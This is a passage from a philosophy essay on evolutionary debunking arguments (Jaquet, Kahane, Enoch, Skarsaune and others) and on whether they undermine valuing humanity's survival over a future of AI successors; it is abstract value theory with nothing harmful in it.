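3. Tribalism has produced many false beliefs, including racist ones.
4. Each of the last two points is evidence that tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
5. So the belief that human interests matter more is unjustified to the extent that it depends on tribalism.

Drawing on the philosopher Édouard Machery, Jaquet describes tribalism as a three-step process. People notice which groups matter in their surroundings. They then use markers such as language, clothing and skin colour to tell who belongs to their own group. Finally, they adopt different attitudes towards insiders and outsiders, including different views about what they owe each group.

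Jaquet thinks people treat animals in the same way. Young children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals, and it takes a lot of schooling to change their minds. Humans are easy to recognise because they walk upright, talk and wear clothes. People also tend to deny animals sophisticated thoughts and emotions, as they often do with human outsiders. In one experiment, British participants linked animal words such as "wild" with French names more often than with English ones. But this result shows only that people associate foreigners with animals, and it is less clear that they think of animals as foreigners.

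The second premise concerns the origin of tribalism. Our ancestors lived in tribes of a few thousand people for at least 50,000 years, and possibly much longer. Members of a tribe that size could not all know one another, so it helped them to recognise and trust members they had never met. Jaquet adds that even infants prefer insiders. Scientists disagree about whether tribalism is an adaptation or a by-product, but he thinks his argument works either way.

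Jaquet has to do more than trace the belief back to evolution, because the ability to do arithmetic also evolved. Selection favoured correct counting because someone who miscounted the lions near the camp was in danger. Tribal loyalty, however, could help people cooperate whether or not outsiders really mattered less. Jaquet denies that this argument casts the same doubt on all moral beliefs, because he thinks the evidence that tribalism evolved is much stronger than the evidence that the moral sense as a whole did.

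### The record of false beliefs

The third premise also supports a separate argument. Tribalism's bad record is reason enough to distrust it, wherever it came from, as is the case with horoscopes. Jaquet offers this argument to readers who believe that evolution has led people towards moral truth. It would also work if children learned tribalism from their parents, which makes it a useful fallback, since young children put humans before animals less often than adults do.

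Much of Jaquet's evidence concerns race. In one study, job applicants with typically white names received 50% more invitations to interview than equally qualified applicants with typically black names. Another study analysed twelve seasons of professional basketball in the United States and found that both black and white referees were more likely to call fouls on players of the other race. Jaquet thinks tribalism led the employers to falsely believe that some applicants were less qualified, and the referees to falsely believe that some players had committed fouls.

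However, these are mistakes about facts, and the belief about Kate and Hugh is a moral one. Jaquet says that tribalism also produces false moral beliefs, such as the belief that black lives matter less, but he admits that these are harder to study. Hopster (2019) reports in *The Speciesism Debate* that the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks racists rely on false factual claims, while a speciesist may rely only on the intuition that it matters whose pain it is. Someone could be right about everything Kate feels and still give more weight to Hugh.

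Jaquet can reply that tribalism itself leads people to accept the false claims. Once people regard a group as outsiders, they tend to deny that its members think and feel as they do. On this view, racists' factual mistakes do not excuse tribalism, because tribalism helped to cause them. But that does not show that tribalism would mislead people about what matters if they had all the facts right.

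### Special duties to family and friends

Tribalism's track record also depends on which beliefs one attributes to it. Most people think they owe more to their relatives and friends than to strangers. If tribalism produced these beliefs and they are true, it is more reliable than Jaquet suggests.

He answers that these beliefs probably come from sources other than tribalism. Tribalism helps large groups of strangers cooperate, whereas the sense of duty to family probably comes from kin altruism, and the sense of duty to friends from reciprocal altruism, the tendency to help those who help in return. He also answers that the beliefs may be unjustified anyway, because kin altruism and reciprocal altruism evolved too.

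The first answer protects Jaquet's argument based on tribalism's record of false beliefs, because true beliefs about family would no longer count in tribalism's favour. But it does not protect family duties from his evolutionary argument, and in the second answer he accepts that they may be unjustified. Someone who accepts the evolutionary argument may therefore have to doubt that they owe more to their own child than to a stranger's. Many people are surer of that duty than of any theory about justification. They may conclude that a belief's evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit it, but they could still distrust tribalism because of its record.

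Kin altruism can also distort judgment. An official who gives his nephew a job may sincerely but wrongly believe that the nephew was the best candidate. But special duties can have justifications that don't depend on kin altruism. For example, children need particular adults to take responsibility for them, and parents are usually in the best position to do it.

Special duties also do not show that humans matter more. A person has to feed their own dog but not a wild coyote, even though they have similar minds and hunger is just as bad for the coyote. Similarly, Hugh's relatives may have to attend to his bath before Kate's nap, but this does not mean the bath matters more.

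Larger groups are a harder case for Jaquet. Many people think they owe more to their fellow citizens than to foreigners, and he expects tribalism to operate in groups like nations. If some of these beliefs are true, tribalism produces some true beliefs as well as false ones. Humanity is also a large group of strangers, so on Jaquet's account, the forum writer who compared her preference for humans to her preference for her family was probably comparing the results of two different mechanisms. She could therefore be right to favour her family but wrong to favour her species.

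### Hopster on the method

Hopster thinks debunking arguments are most useful when a debate has come down to conflicting intuitions, as Kagan suggested the debate about speciesism had. Speciesists have the intuition that human pain matters more, but Singer also relies on an intuition, that the line between beings that can feel and beings that cannot is morally important. Hopster replies that one intuition may be more reliable than the other. For instance, disgust evolved to protect people from harmful food and parasites, so a moral intuition that comes from disgust is probably unreliable.

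He thinks speciesist intuitions are a promising target because they usually benefit the people who have them, whether or not they are true. However, he calls the evidence preliminary and warns that surveys can easily misclassify people. For example, someone who puts a human before a turtle may accept that similar interests deserve equal weight, but think that humans and turtles seldom have similar interests. They may reason that human parents suffer terribly when they lose a child, while green sea turtles do not look after their young.

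Besides his debunking argument, Hopster argues directly against the principle that it matters whether an interest belongs to a human. He points out that a racist could claim in the same way that it matters whether an interest belongs to a white man. If this objection succeeds, it is a rebutting defeater rather than an undercutting one.

Hopster also examines an earlier argument by Jaquet, published in 2019. Most people who eat meat do not want to harm animals unnecessarily, but they do so by eating it. This conflict causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They could relieve it by giving up meat, but most find it easier to decide that animals don't matter much. Jaquet concluded that their belief that humans matter more is unjustified, because it comes from a wish to feel better, which has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

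Hopster objects that Jaquet's original definition of speciesism is too broad. It covers anyone who thinks that humans differ from other animals in some way that matters morally. That includes even Singer, who thinks that death can be a greater loss for a being that is aware of its existence over time. Jaquet's later argument avoids this problem because it concerns only like interests. Hopster also objects that nobody knows how much of people's speciesism comes from eating meat, since dissonance may be only one of several causes.

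### Adding up the causes

Jaquet thinks that dissonance and tribalism both contribute to the belief that humans matter more, and he proposes a formula for combining them. Let C1 be a person's actual credence in this claim, C2 the part of it that comes from dissonance, and C3 the part that comes from tribalism. According to Jaquet, their justified credence is then at most

C1 − (C2 + C3).

For example, if someone has a credence of 0.9 that humans matter more, and dissonance contributes 0.2 of that and tribalism 0.3, their corrected credence is 0.9 − (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. They should then think that humans probably do not matter more. Jaquet expects the corrected credence to be below 0.5 in general, but he does not measure either contribution.

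The formula works only if the two contributions do not overlap. Suppose that dissonance and tribalism affect someone only in combination. The person's credence is 0.9 with both influences and 0.5 if either or both are removed. Removing either one alone lowers the credence by 0.4, so C2 and C3 are both 0.4. The formula then gives 0.9 − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.1 instead of 0.5, because it counts the same 0.4 twice.

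Even when the contributions do not overlap, removing evidence can take a person's credence below 0.5 only if their other evidence already supported a credence below 0.5, as in the earlier case of opposing intuitions. In the example that gives 0.4, dissonance and tribalism must have raised the person's credence from 0.4. Someone whose other evidence was evenly balanced would return to 0.5.

Tribalism's bad record might also be a reason to choose a lower starting credence that humans matter more. Suppose people have claimed that members of their own group matter more than outsiders for ten groups, based on things such as race, caste and nation, and the claim was false for nine of them. Someone who knew only that the human species was another such group might start with a credence of 0.1. But this argument does more than remove evidence, because it uses the earlier cases as new evidence that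 humans do not matter more. It also assumes that the human species is like the other groups, which a speciesist will deny.

### From animals' interests to humanity's future

Kate and Hugh both exist, and someone has to weigh their interests against each other. The painless replacement described earlier involves no such conflict. A person can give everyone's interests equal weight and still hold attitude (b), that the continued existence of humanity is good in itself. Jaquet's argument does not address that attitude, and the principle that like interests deserve equal weight does not determine which beings should exist.

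Some of the suspect influences are also weaker for AI successors. Dissonance should contribute almost nothing, since people don't eat them. On the earlier illustrative numbers, that leaves only the 0.3 from tribalism, which would lower a credence of 0.9 to 0.6, still above one half. Tribalism may contribute less than 0.3 as well, because Jaquet thinks people recognise humans partly by their speech, and AIs can already talk.

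Hopster's point about self-serving intuitions has less force here too. Believing that animals matter less lets people eat and experiment on them. People who regret that humanity will end after they die gain no benefit as obvious, although their regret might earn them a reputation for loyalty.

Singer's account of human evolution also makes this preference harder to debunk. He denies that selection favoured concern for the species as such, and uses this to argue that impartial concern comes from reason. A critic can still call concern for humanity a by-product of tribalism. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer consider universal benevolence a by-product too, so the critic has to show that tribalism is a less reliable source than whatever produced universal benevolence. The belief that humanity's existence is good in itself may well fail their conditions of self-evidence and agreement, since careful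 thinkers disagree about it, but that objection doesn't depend on evolution.

Hopster suggests how someone might defend the preference without relying on loyalty. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined that intelligent but disgusting aliens invade the Earth and threaten to exterminate humanity, and that people respond with calls to "defend humanity". Williams thought this showed that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea. Hopster objects that people can have an idea that isn't a good one. He prefers to appeal to what humans have achieved together. Over many generations they have learned about their own origins and their place in the universe, and built institutions for art, science and healthcare. He argues that these achievements may make humanity worth preserving, perhaps more so than other species, and that thinking so need not be "mere prejudice".

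This is a good reason to prefer a human future to an empty planet, but a weaker reason to prefer humans to AI successors, who could look after the libraries and continue the research. If the culture is what matters, the argument supports attitude (d), that beings with human values should shape the future, more than it supports (b). A defender of (b) would also have to explain why it matters that humans are the ones who carry on the work.

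## Whether the argument debunks impartial values too

Anyone who argues that AI successors would make the future at least as good as humans would has to judge futures by some value, and people's belief in that value also has a causal history. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hoped to avoid debunking by relying on universal benevolence, which they thought evolution could not explain. Kahane argues that even if they are right about this, and evolution does explain partiality, they still cannot reach utilitarianism, because evolution also explains the belief that pain is bad, and utilitarians need that belief.

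### Whose good, and what is good

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the principle of universal benevolence is empty without an account of what is good for people. For example, if a doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain, one of whom is her cousin, the principle forbids her to favour the cousin but gives her no reason to think that relieving pain is good for either patient. If she believed that pain was good for people, she could follow the principle by withholding the drug from both.

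Almost any such account includes the belief that pain is bad, and evolution explains that belief very easily. Street asks her readers to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking and sought it out. It would leave few descendants compared with creatures that hated the feeling. Selection would have favoured the hatred whether or not pain was really bad. The belief therefore seems to fail one of the conditions that de Lazari-Radek and Singer set for trusting an intuition, that it should have no plausible debunking explanation. Kahane concludes that they face a dilemma:

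1. Either an evolutionary explanation of this kind is enough to discredit a belief, or it is not.
2. If it is enough, people lose their justification for favouring themselves and their kin, but they also lose their justification for believing that pain is bad.
3. If it is not enough, people can go on believing that pain is bad, but they can also go on favouring themselves and their kin.
4. So an argument from evolution cannot discredit partiality and spare the belief that pain is bad.

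De Lazari-Radek and Singer had briefly considered this difficulty, and replied that if evolution explains every theory of well-being, nobody can prefer one theory because it alone escapes debunking, so the debate returns to where it was before the debunking argument. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great in any way, rather than resume their disagreement.

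Evolution explains some beliefs about well-being better than others. Kahane thinks beliefs about pleasure and pain are the easiest to explain, with the belief that it is good to get what one wants probably a close second. He thinks the hardest to explain are the views that a good life consists in ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths or in celibate communion with God. Someone who discarded every belief with an evolutionary explanation might keep one of these views. If they kept the second, universal benevolence would commit them to promoting celibate prayer for everyone. Kahane thinks it would be odd if discarding those beliefs left exactly the theory that some philosophers already held.

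In an unpublished draft, Davies (2015) finds a gap in Sidgwick's case for universal benevolence. Sidgwick based it partly on the claim that nobody's good is more important than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. That claim is true if everyone's good has the same positive importance, but it is also true if nobody's good has any importance. Davies finds it persuasive only in the second sense. Someone who agrees with him can accept that the good of humans and the good of AI successors are equally important from the point of view of the universe, and still see no objective reason to promote either.

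### Four ways to protect the belief about pain

Kahane considers four ways in which de Lazari-Radek and Singer might defend the belief that pain is bad.

They could deny that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad. Kahane thinks this is hopeless and points out that their own argument against partiality depends on that explanation. A disposition to put one's own child first would have brought no advantage to a parent who didn't know what was good for a child, or who thought burns and hunger were good for one. If selection favoured partiality, it must have done so along with some beliefs about well-being, surely including the belief that pain is bad.

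Critics of partiality could appeal to reason to defend impartial values. They could say that evolution led people to believe that pain is bad and that, by a lucky coincidence, reason independently confirms it. Aubé Beaudoin (2015), in *La réponse naturelle*, argues that this is an inadequate answer to Street, because a realist has to explain why so many judgements that are probably true were also useful to hold. Kahane objects that defenders of partiality can appeal to reason too. Many people say that they have reflected carefully and still think they owe more to their own children. A critic may answer that these people mistake the influence of evolution for reason, but someone can say the same about those who judge that pain is bad. If the critic can show by argument alone that partiality does not survive reflection, they do not need to appeal to evolution.

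Defenders of impartial values could appeal to firm convictions. In a third-factor reply, someone who is certain that pain is bad might use that conviction to explain why evolution led people to a true belief about it. This looks circular, but proponents answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they see. Kahane does not settle the question, saying only that if people may rely on their conviction about pain, a mother may also rely on her conviction that she owes more to her own daughter than to a stranger's. It would be ironic for Singer to make this appeal, because he has spent much of his career criticising philosophers for clinging to intuitions in the face of arguments.

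Finally, they could give up moral realism. If what is bad depends on people's attitudes, pain is bad because people hate it, and it makes no difference that evolution caused the hatred. But people's attitudes are also partial, so partiality becomes equally respectable, and universal benevolence becomes very hard to defend. Kahane thinks the choice is between realism, which keeps universal benevolence but leaves no justified belief that pain is bad, and anti-realism, which keeps the badness of pain but gives up universal benevolence. He thinks many people would find the anti-realist option far more attractive. Singer once told Kahane that he would be inclined towards some form of anti-realism if realists could not answer the debunking argument.

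Someone who values human survival can also take all four routes. They can question the evolutionary explanation, claim that their belief survives reflection, treat it as a firm conviction, or say that valuing survival expresses an attitude rather than a belief about independent facts. A critic who takes one of these routes to defend the value of happiness has to explain why someone who values human survival can't do the same.

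### Whether pain is a special case

A critic could answer the dilemma by finding a defence of the belief that pain is bad that works for no other belief about value. The obvious candidate is direct acquaintance. A person with a burnt hand seems to feel the badness of the pain directly, rather than infer it or rely on an instinct about it.

Kahane agrees that pain may be bad because of how it feels, but he distinguishes noticing the feeling from noticing that it is bad. For a realist, pain is bad whatever anyone's attitude to it, and it is unclear how a person could discover this by attending to their own pain. Evolution would also have disposed anyone in pain to believe that their state is bad, so people cannot be sure that introspection produced the belief. This reply is not conclusive, since many people will be more confident that agony is bad than that Kahane's distinction is sound. If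 direct acquaintance can show that pain is bad, it helps critics of valuing human survival rather than defenders, because nobody feels the value of humanity's existence as they feel a burn.

In their 2014 book on Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer offered another defence. They argued that the feel of pain is enough to make people avoid it, so also believing that it is bad gave no advantage. By contrast, they said, the belief that incest is wrong can give an advantage, because some people are attracted to relatives. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, thinks the two cases are too similar for this defence to succeed. Most people already dislike pain and feel disgust at incest, though some seek out pain and some are tempted by incest. The belief that pain is bad may also be a side effect of an evolved dislike of pain. That would be enough to debunk the belief, because selection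 favoured the dislike for reasons other than pain being bad.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, challenges the claim that the dislike of pain evolved. He agrees that an animal that already hates pain gains little from believing that pain is bad. The belief might even do harm, if it made the animal so eager for relief that it neglected its young. But Street takes for granted in her example that injuries hurt, and Bramble asks why they do. He imagines that the earliest animals already hated pain, whatever caused it, but that injuries did not hurt them. A chance mutation then made injury painful for some of them, and these animals avoided injury better than their rivals and left more descendants. If the hatred of pain came before this selection, a realist can say that animals hated pain because it was bad, and that its badness is so obvious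 that even a simple creature could notice it.

Bramble admits that another evolutionary explanation would debunk the belief. Animals could have evolved to feel pain when injured and to hate pain at the same time, because a single alarm that they hate takes fewer resources than a separate aversion to every danger. He finds this implausible because almost any feeling could then have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems to deserve hatred because of how it feels.

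But pain should also seem this way to us if pain and our hatred of it evolved together. An animal can ignore a mild wish that a feeling would stop, so selection would favour an alarm that is almost impossible to ignore, and such an alarm would probably seem awful in itself to the animal. Bramble's account also leaves much unexplained. It requires animals that hated pain before any injury caused it, and he sets aside the possibility that this early hatred arose for some reason unrelated to either usefulness or badness. If he is right, though, the belief that pain is bad has a sound origin that partiality may lack, and the dilemma fails. A critic could then consistently count the pleasures and pains of AI successors, but would still have to defend any other value they relied on.

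### Making well-being subjective

Jaquet prefers to combine realism about morality with a subjective account of well-being. On this view, torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, but pain is bad for a person because that person dislikes it. If evolution had made people desire pain, pain would have been good for them, and they would have been right to think so. The evolutionary origin of people's beliefs about well-being therefore doesn't undermine those beliefs, because evolution also shaped the attitudes that make them true. Universal benevolence is still objectively true on this view, and Jaquet thinks it escapes debunking because evolution did not favour it.

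A critic may suspect that Jaquet has made well-being subjective only to save utilitarianism. He raises a similar suspicion about religion. If evolution made people believe in God, a believer could not rescue their faith by claiming that God's omniscience depends on human attitudes. He answers that there are independent grounds for treating well-being differently from morality. It is hard to see how something could be good for a person who would never want or enjoy it, even if they were rational and fully informed. And finding out whether Charles Manson's life of murder was good for him would require knowing about his state of mind, but finding out whether the murders were wrong does not.

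A harder objection is that Jaquet's theory still contains an objective claim. It says that getting what they want is good for people, which would be true whether or not anybody wanted it to be, and evolution might explain why people believe this. Jaquet doubts that it does. He argues that desires already move people to act, so a further desire to satisfy them would have added little. Some desires are also better left unsatisfied, such as a desire for one's best friend's partner. He thinks people reached the general claim by reasoning from examples such as pleasure and health, but admits that this whole account is speculative.

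His solution creates a problem for critics of valuing human survival. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, AI successors can have it, but so can humans, and some humans want humanity to survive. A utilitarian who counts every desire has to count this one, whatever its evolutionary origin. They could exclude desires about matters beyond a person's own life, but they would have to justify this separately. Even if the desire counts, it is only one consideration among many, and in the case of painless replacement the last humans do not have it.

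### Whether local debunking can stay local

The objection that the argument proves too much also has a broader form that does not depend on pain. If all moral beliefs come from a moral sense that evolved because it was useful, an argument that discredits speciesism for this reason also discredits the belief that speciesism is wrong. In his paper on tribalism, Jaquet answers that humans may have no separate moral sense. They may judge that stealing is wrong with the same general ability that tells them that two and two make four, and that ability probably evolved because it gave true answers.

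Jaquet supports this with an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Our ancestors would have done just as well without being able to see the stars. They evolved eyes because seeing things on Earth was useful, but eyes detect whatever sends light in their direction, including stars. Similarly, people who evolved the intelligence to discover useful truths may also be able to discover moral ones. Jaquet claims only that the case for an evolved moral sense is weaker than the case for evolved tribalism, not that he has shown people can discover moral truths.

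The analogy does not explain how moral truths would reach the mind. Starlight enters the eye, and scientists can trace its path and check what people see with instruments. Nobody has given a comparable account of moral insight. Partialists can use the analogy too, by claiming that intelligent people simply see that parents have special duties. The analogy also does not answer Kahane's dilemma, which does not assume that people have a moral sense. Even if the ability to make moral judgements is part of general reasoning, evolution may still explain the particular belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains tribalism.

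Disagreement raises a separate doubt about moral intuition, because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Jaquet replies that people notice moral controversies and overlook how much they agree on, and that philosophers disagree just as much about metaphysics and religion. So moral intuition may be less reliable than observation but no less reliable than intuition in other parts of philosophy. This reply will reassure only those who trust philosophical intuitions in general.

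Several philosophers doubt that anyone can debunk some moral beliefs and spare others. Three years before he published the dilemma about pain, Kahane argued that people who use evolution to support one moral view against another cannot consistently accept the global argument. Cosker-Rowland describes the other main objections. Katia Vavova, like Kahane, argues that people reach impartial concern by using reasoning to extend their concern for kin, and that reasoning from a suspect starting point gives a suspect result. Folke Tersman suggests that impartial intuitions may be a legacy of Christianity. Regina Rini thinks that local debunking leads to an infinite regress. Someone who calls a source of moral beliefs unreliable is making a judgement about morality, so they have to show that this judgement comes from a reliable source, then that their judgement about that source is reliable too,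 and so on.

Cosker-Rowland answers that critics can keep a belief as long as there is no good reason to think its source unreliable; they do not have to prove the source reliable. Suppose that Blake watches a short video in an experiment, then reads some data on virtual reality therapy for anxiety, which convince her that the therapy works. Afterwards the experimenters tell her that hidden cues in the video made half the participants read the data favourably, and that they cannot reveal which half she was in. Blake should now stop trusting her judgement, but Alice, who never took part and has read all the evidence on the therapy, can go on believing that it works. A debunking argument therefore undermines a belief only when it is held on a particular basis, so it may succeed against someone who values humanity out of group loyalty and fail against someone who values it for another reason.

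Cosker-Rowland looks for beliefs that would survive debunking, to show that local debunking is possible. One is the view that people have reason to do only what serves one of their desires or aims. Philosophers accept this view because of abstract considerations, for example that what a person has reason to believe depends on what they already believe. There is no good reason to think that finding such considerations persuasive helped our ancestors survive.

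The conviction that people have reason to relieve a stranger's agony or hunger might also survive the debunking argument. De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim that selection favoured direct concern only for oneself, one's relatives and one's partners or group. If so, evolution explains why I hate my own pain but not why a stranger's pain should matter to me. This is a promising answer to Kahane, who accepts their claim for the sake of argument. He could reply that people care about a stranger's agony because they already believe that agony is bad, and that this belief evolved. Cosker-Rowland finds by introspection that the conviction comes directly, not by generalising from one's own case, but introspection is a poor guide to a conviction's origin. The claim about selection is also uncertain. Evolution might have given people a broad aversion to violence because this kept them from hurting their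 own families.

Cosker-Rowland concludes that local debunking can work but that its best-known examples fail. They do not discredit every form of egoism, nor do they discredit the belief that one should not kill innocent strangers. Debunking is more useful against narrower targets, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment for its own sake, since communities that punished people who broke agreements would have cooperated better whether or not the belief was true. The preference for human survival is also a narrow target, so general scepticism about local debunking is not enough to defend it. The success of the argument against it depends on whether the values a critic would put in its place have similar explanations.

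### The values that favour AI successors

Someone might rank AI successors above humans because the AIs would be happier or more intelligent, or because their civilisation would be more complex or grow further. Of these four values, Kahane's ranking directly covers only happiness. He also warns against speculating about what evolution could produce, and notes that authors tend to find evolutionary explanations for views they already reject. Any evolutionary explanation of why people value intelligence, complexity or growth is therefore conjecture.

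The belief that happiness is good is the easiest to explain by evolution. The belief that it matters equally whoever has it may escape debunking, if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right. But an argument for AI successors often depends on a further belief, that a future is better if it contains more happy beings. A person can want everyone alive to be happy without believing this. Evolution does not obviously explain this further belief, because selection would have favoured wanting more children of one's own, which differs from wanting more happy strangers. Its defenders still have to argue for it, and it helps their case only if happiness is good.

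Page reportedly asked Musk why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, and some people may think that more intelligent beings have a better claim to the future. Early humans would have benefited from admiring clever companions and learning from them, whether or not intelligence was valuable in itself. The belief may also be self-serving, since humans could use it to justify their treatment of animals as long as they knew of no cleverer beings. A critic who distrusts the preference for humans because it flatters humans should be equally suspicious of this standard, which people may have adopted because it put humans first, even though it now favours AI successors.

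Intelligence is also useful, which is a reason to want it whether or not we evolved to admire it. Anyone who wants to cure a disease has reason to want the ability to do so. But if intelligence matters because of what it achieves, the critic has to say which achievements are worth having.

It is harder to say why people would have evolved to value complexity. Perhaps they enjoy intricate and varied surroundings because such places once offered more food. This is only a guess, which on Cosker-Rowland's principle is not a good enough reason to give up a belief. The value of complexity may therefore survive debunking, but it only weakly supports replacing humans with AI successors, because a future with both could be more varied than one with AI successors alone. We also need some other value to judge when complexity is good, since people don't think a disease is better for being more complicated.

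Page thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy, and many people admire civilisations that expand. Lineages disposed to spread tend to become more common than those that are not, so selection could easily have favoured a desire for more territory, resources and descendants, whether or not a larger civilisation was better. Hanson might accept this explanation, because he treats selection as a guide to value. But it is a problem for a critic who uses evolution to discredit attachment to humanity, because the same argument would also discredit valuing growth.

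A successionist could retreat to the values that Kahane finds hardest to explain by evolution, such as the contemplation of deep philosophical truths. An artificial mind might contemplate them for a million years without getting hungry or bored. But this would be an unusual argument for AI successors, and few people would accept that happiness has no value compared with contemplation. Kahane also points out that such ideals may have other suspect origins. For example, they may have lasted because they served a social function.

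### Parity between the two sides

If evolutionary explanations weaken the belief in happiness as well as the belief in the special worth of humanity, it matters whether a critic applies them to both. Suppose someone puts the well-being in a human future at 100 and the well-being in a future of AI successors at 125. They think that human continuation, if it has special worth, adds a further 40. Their credence that well-being is good is 0.9, and their credence that human continuation has special worth is 0.75. If they weight each value by their credence in it, then:

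Human future = 0.9 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 120

AI successors = 0.9 × 125 = 112.5

Now an evolutionary explanation lowers their credence in the special worth of human continuation from 0.75 to 0.5. The value of the human future falls to 90 + 20, or 110, which is less than the value of the AI successors' future. But suppose a similar explanation lowers their credence that well-being is good by the same proportion, from 0.9 to 0.6. The human future is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.5 × 40, or 80, and the AI successors' future is worth 0.6 × 125, or 75, so the human future is again worth more. The AI successors' future ranked higher only because the critic had debunked one belief and not the other.

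An evolutionary explanation of why people value happiness prevents critics from treating the claim that humanity's existence is good in itself as uniquely suspect, but it does not support that claim. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other in court, and one lawyer shows that the other side's witness was drunk. If the lawyer's own witness turns out to have been drunk too, the jury has no reason to prefer that witness, but it has not gained a reason to believe the other one.

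The parity need not be exact. There is far better evidence that evolution explains people's hatred of pain than that it explains attitude (b), the belief that the continued existence of humanity is good in itself. This favours the defender of human survival. But almost everyone is surer that agony is bad than that the universe is better for containing humans. If firm convictions can withstand debunking, the belief about agony will withstand it more easily, which favours the critic.

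A successionist can also drop the evolutionary argument. Kahane advises utilitarians to stop using debunking arguments and defend their view on other grounds. A successionist who took this advice would have to argue directly that human survival has no special worth, and could no longer dismiss the opposing belief because of its origins.

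## Whether the goodness of survival can be assumed

Realists can also defend evolved moral beliefs by assuming that survival is good. The philosopher David Enoch does this, and if he is right, evolution may have pushed people towards moral truths. The assumption is awkward in a debate about human survival because it is close to the belief that critics want to debunk.

### Enoch's pre-established harmony

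In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) argues that the hardest problem for a realist is to explain why people's beliefs about value match independent truths about value. On his version of realism, moral truths cannot have caused the beliefs, because they have no effects in the physical world, and the beliefs cannot have made the truths true.

Enoch's solution is a third factor that explains both. Two clocks can show the same time although neither affects the other, because one person set them both. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, sets out his explanation roughly as follows:

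1. Survival and reproduction are usually good, at least compared with death and infertility.
2. Natural selection favours creatures whose attitudes help them to survive and reproduce.
3. So selection tends to give creatures favourable attitudes to things that really are good.
4. So evolved beliefs about value have some tendency to be true.

Suppose a mother feels that she must pull her child out of a river. Selection favours the feeling because it keeps children alive. If survival is good, her belief that she ought to rescue the child is true. This explanation does not require that selection favoured the feeling because the belief was true, so it differs from the tracking account that Street rejected. Enoch's statement that evolution "aims" at survival is only a metaphor for what selection tends to produce.

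Enoch's first premise can be true even if survival is good only because it makes other good things possible, and even if the survival of a particularly evil creature is bad. He also thinks that people's moral beliefs are only moderately reliable, so he has to explain only a loose match between those beliefs and the moral truths. People can then improve on their evolved beliefs by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

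An obvious objection is that Enoch has replaced one coincidence with another, since it seems lucky that what evolution promotes is good. He replies that perhaps evolution could not have promoted anything else, and that one coincidence is easier to accept than a separate one for every moral belief. He adds that luck probably helps explain other evolved abilities too, such as mathematical reasoning.

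*Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism* (Pellegrino 2017) offers realists a different answer. Many philosophers think two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If so, survival could not have been bad in a world just like ours. Pellegrino concludes that most of our present moral beliefs would also be true in the possible worlds most similar to ours. But his conclusion assumes the beliefs are true in our world, which a debunker doubts.

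One of the blog's commenters objects that even if evolved beliefs roughly match the moral truth, people who reflect on them are developing their evolved faculties, which may lead them further from the truth. This problem matters more for AI successors, because beliefs that are roughly right about saving a child from a river may not be right about who should inherit the galaxy.

### Starting from pain or from rights

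Other realists use a third factor that has less to do with survival. In *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011), Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex and the welfare of their children pursued these things more vigorously, and so left more offspring. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is good, these judgements tend to be true, because evolution made the things pleasant and their pleasantness makes them good. If humans had evolved to enjoy eating grass, doing so would have been good for them.

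Skarsaune then asks what would follow if pleasure were not usually good or pain not usually bad. People would be wrong to think they have a reason to take an aspirin for a headache, to have an anaesthetic before root-canal surgery, or to avoid hitting themselves with a hammer. So many of their value judgements would be false that scepticism would be correct, and it is no objection to realism that it leads to scepticism in that case.

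Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She argues that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature takes it as a reason to make the sensation stop, so the badness of pain depends on the creature's attitudes. Skarsaune answers that she conflates disliking a sensation with judging it to be bad. An animal without concepts can suffer without making any judgement. He thinks realists need to say only that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it, so they can accept that pain involves dislike.

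Someone who holds attitude (b), that the continued existence of humanity is good in itself, might try to copy Skarsaune's strategy. They would have to show that if (b) is true, evolution would have tended to make people believe it. But selection does not generally favour concern for the species, so this half of the strategy fails. The other half also fails, because if (b) is false, few other beliefs have to be given up. A person could reject (b) and still think that torture is wrong, that headaches are worth curing, and that nobody should kill the people now alive.

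The critic of human survival can make better use of Skarsaune's account. Skarsaune concedes that some evolved tendencies unrelated to pleasure and pain may have led people away from the truth. One of his examples is the tendency to give outsiders a lower moral standing, which he says most people he knows reject. A critic could therefore escape Kahane's dilemma by trusting the belief that pain is bad while distrusting in-group bias. Defenders of partiality have firm convictions too, but much more of what people value depends on pain being bad than on humanity having special worth.

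Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental abilities, including reason. As Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains, these abilities plausibly evolved because they were useful, and many philosophers agree that if rights exist at all, any being with certain mental abilities has them. If a being needs those same abilities to believe it has rights, then any being with that belief is correct. This explanation does not require rights to have influenced evolution.

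Wielenberg's premise does not mention any species, so an AI successor with the relevant abilities would also have rights and could know that it had them. His account therefore supports (c), the objection to killing or displacing living people, and extends a similar protection to conscious machines. It does not support (b), because rights belong to individuals, and nobody violates the rights of people who never exist.

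### The charge of begging the question

Enoch defends the claim that survival is good by saying that it is hard to deny. In *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, Lenman (2014) objects that this appeals to moral intuition when the reliability of moral intuition is in question. Creatures that evolved by surviving would find it hard to deny that survival is good, whether or not it is. He is also puzzled about how anyone could know that evolution aims at something good, and calls the whole story "starkly incredible".

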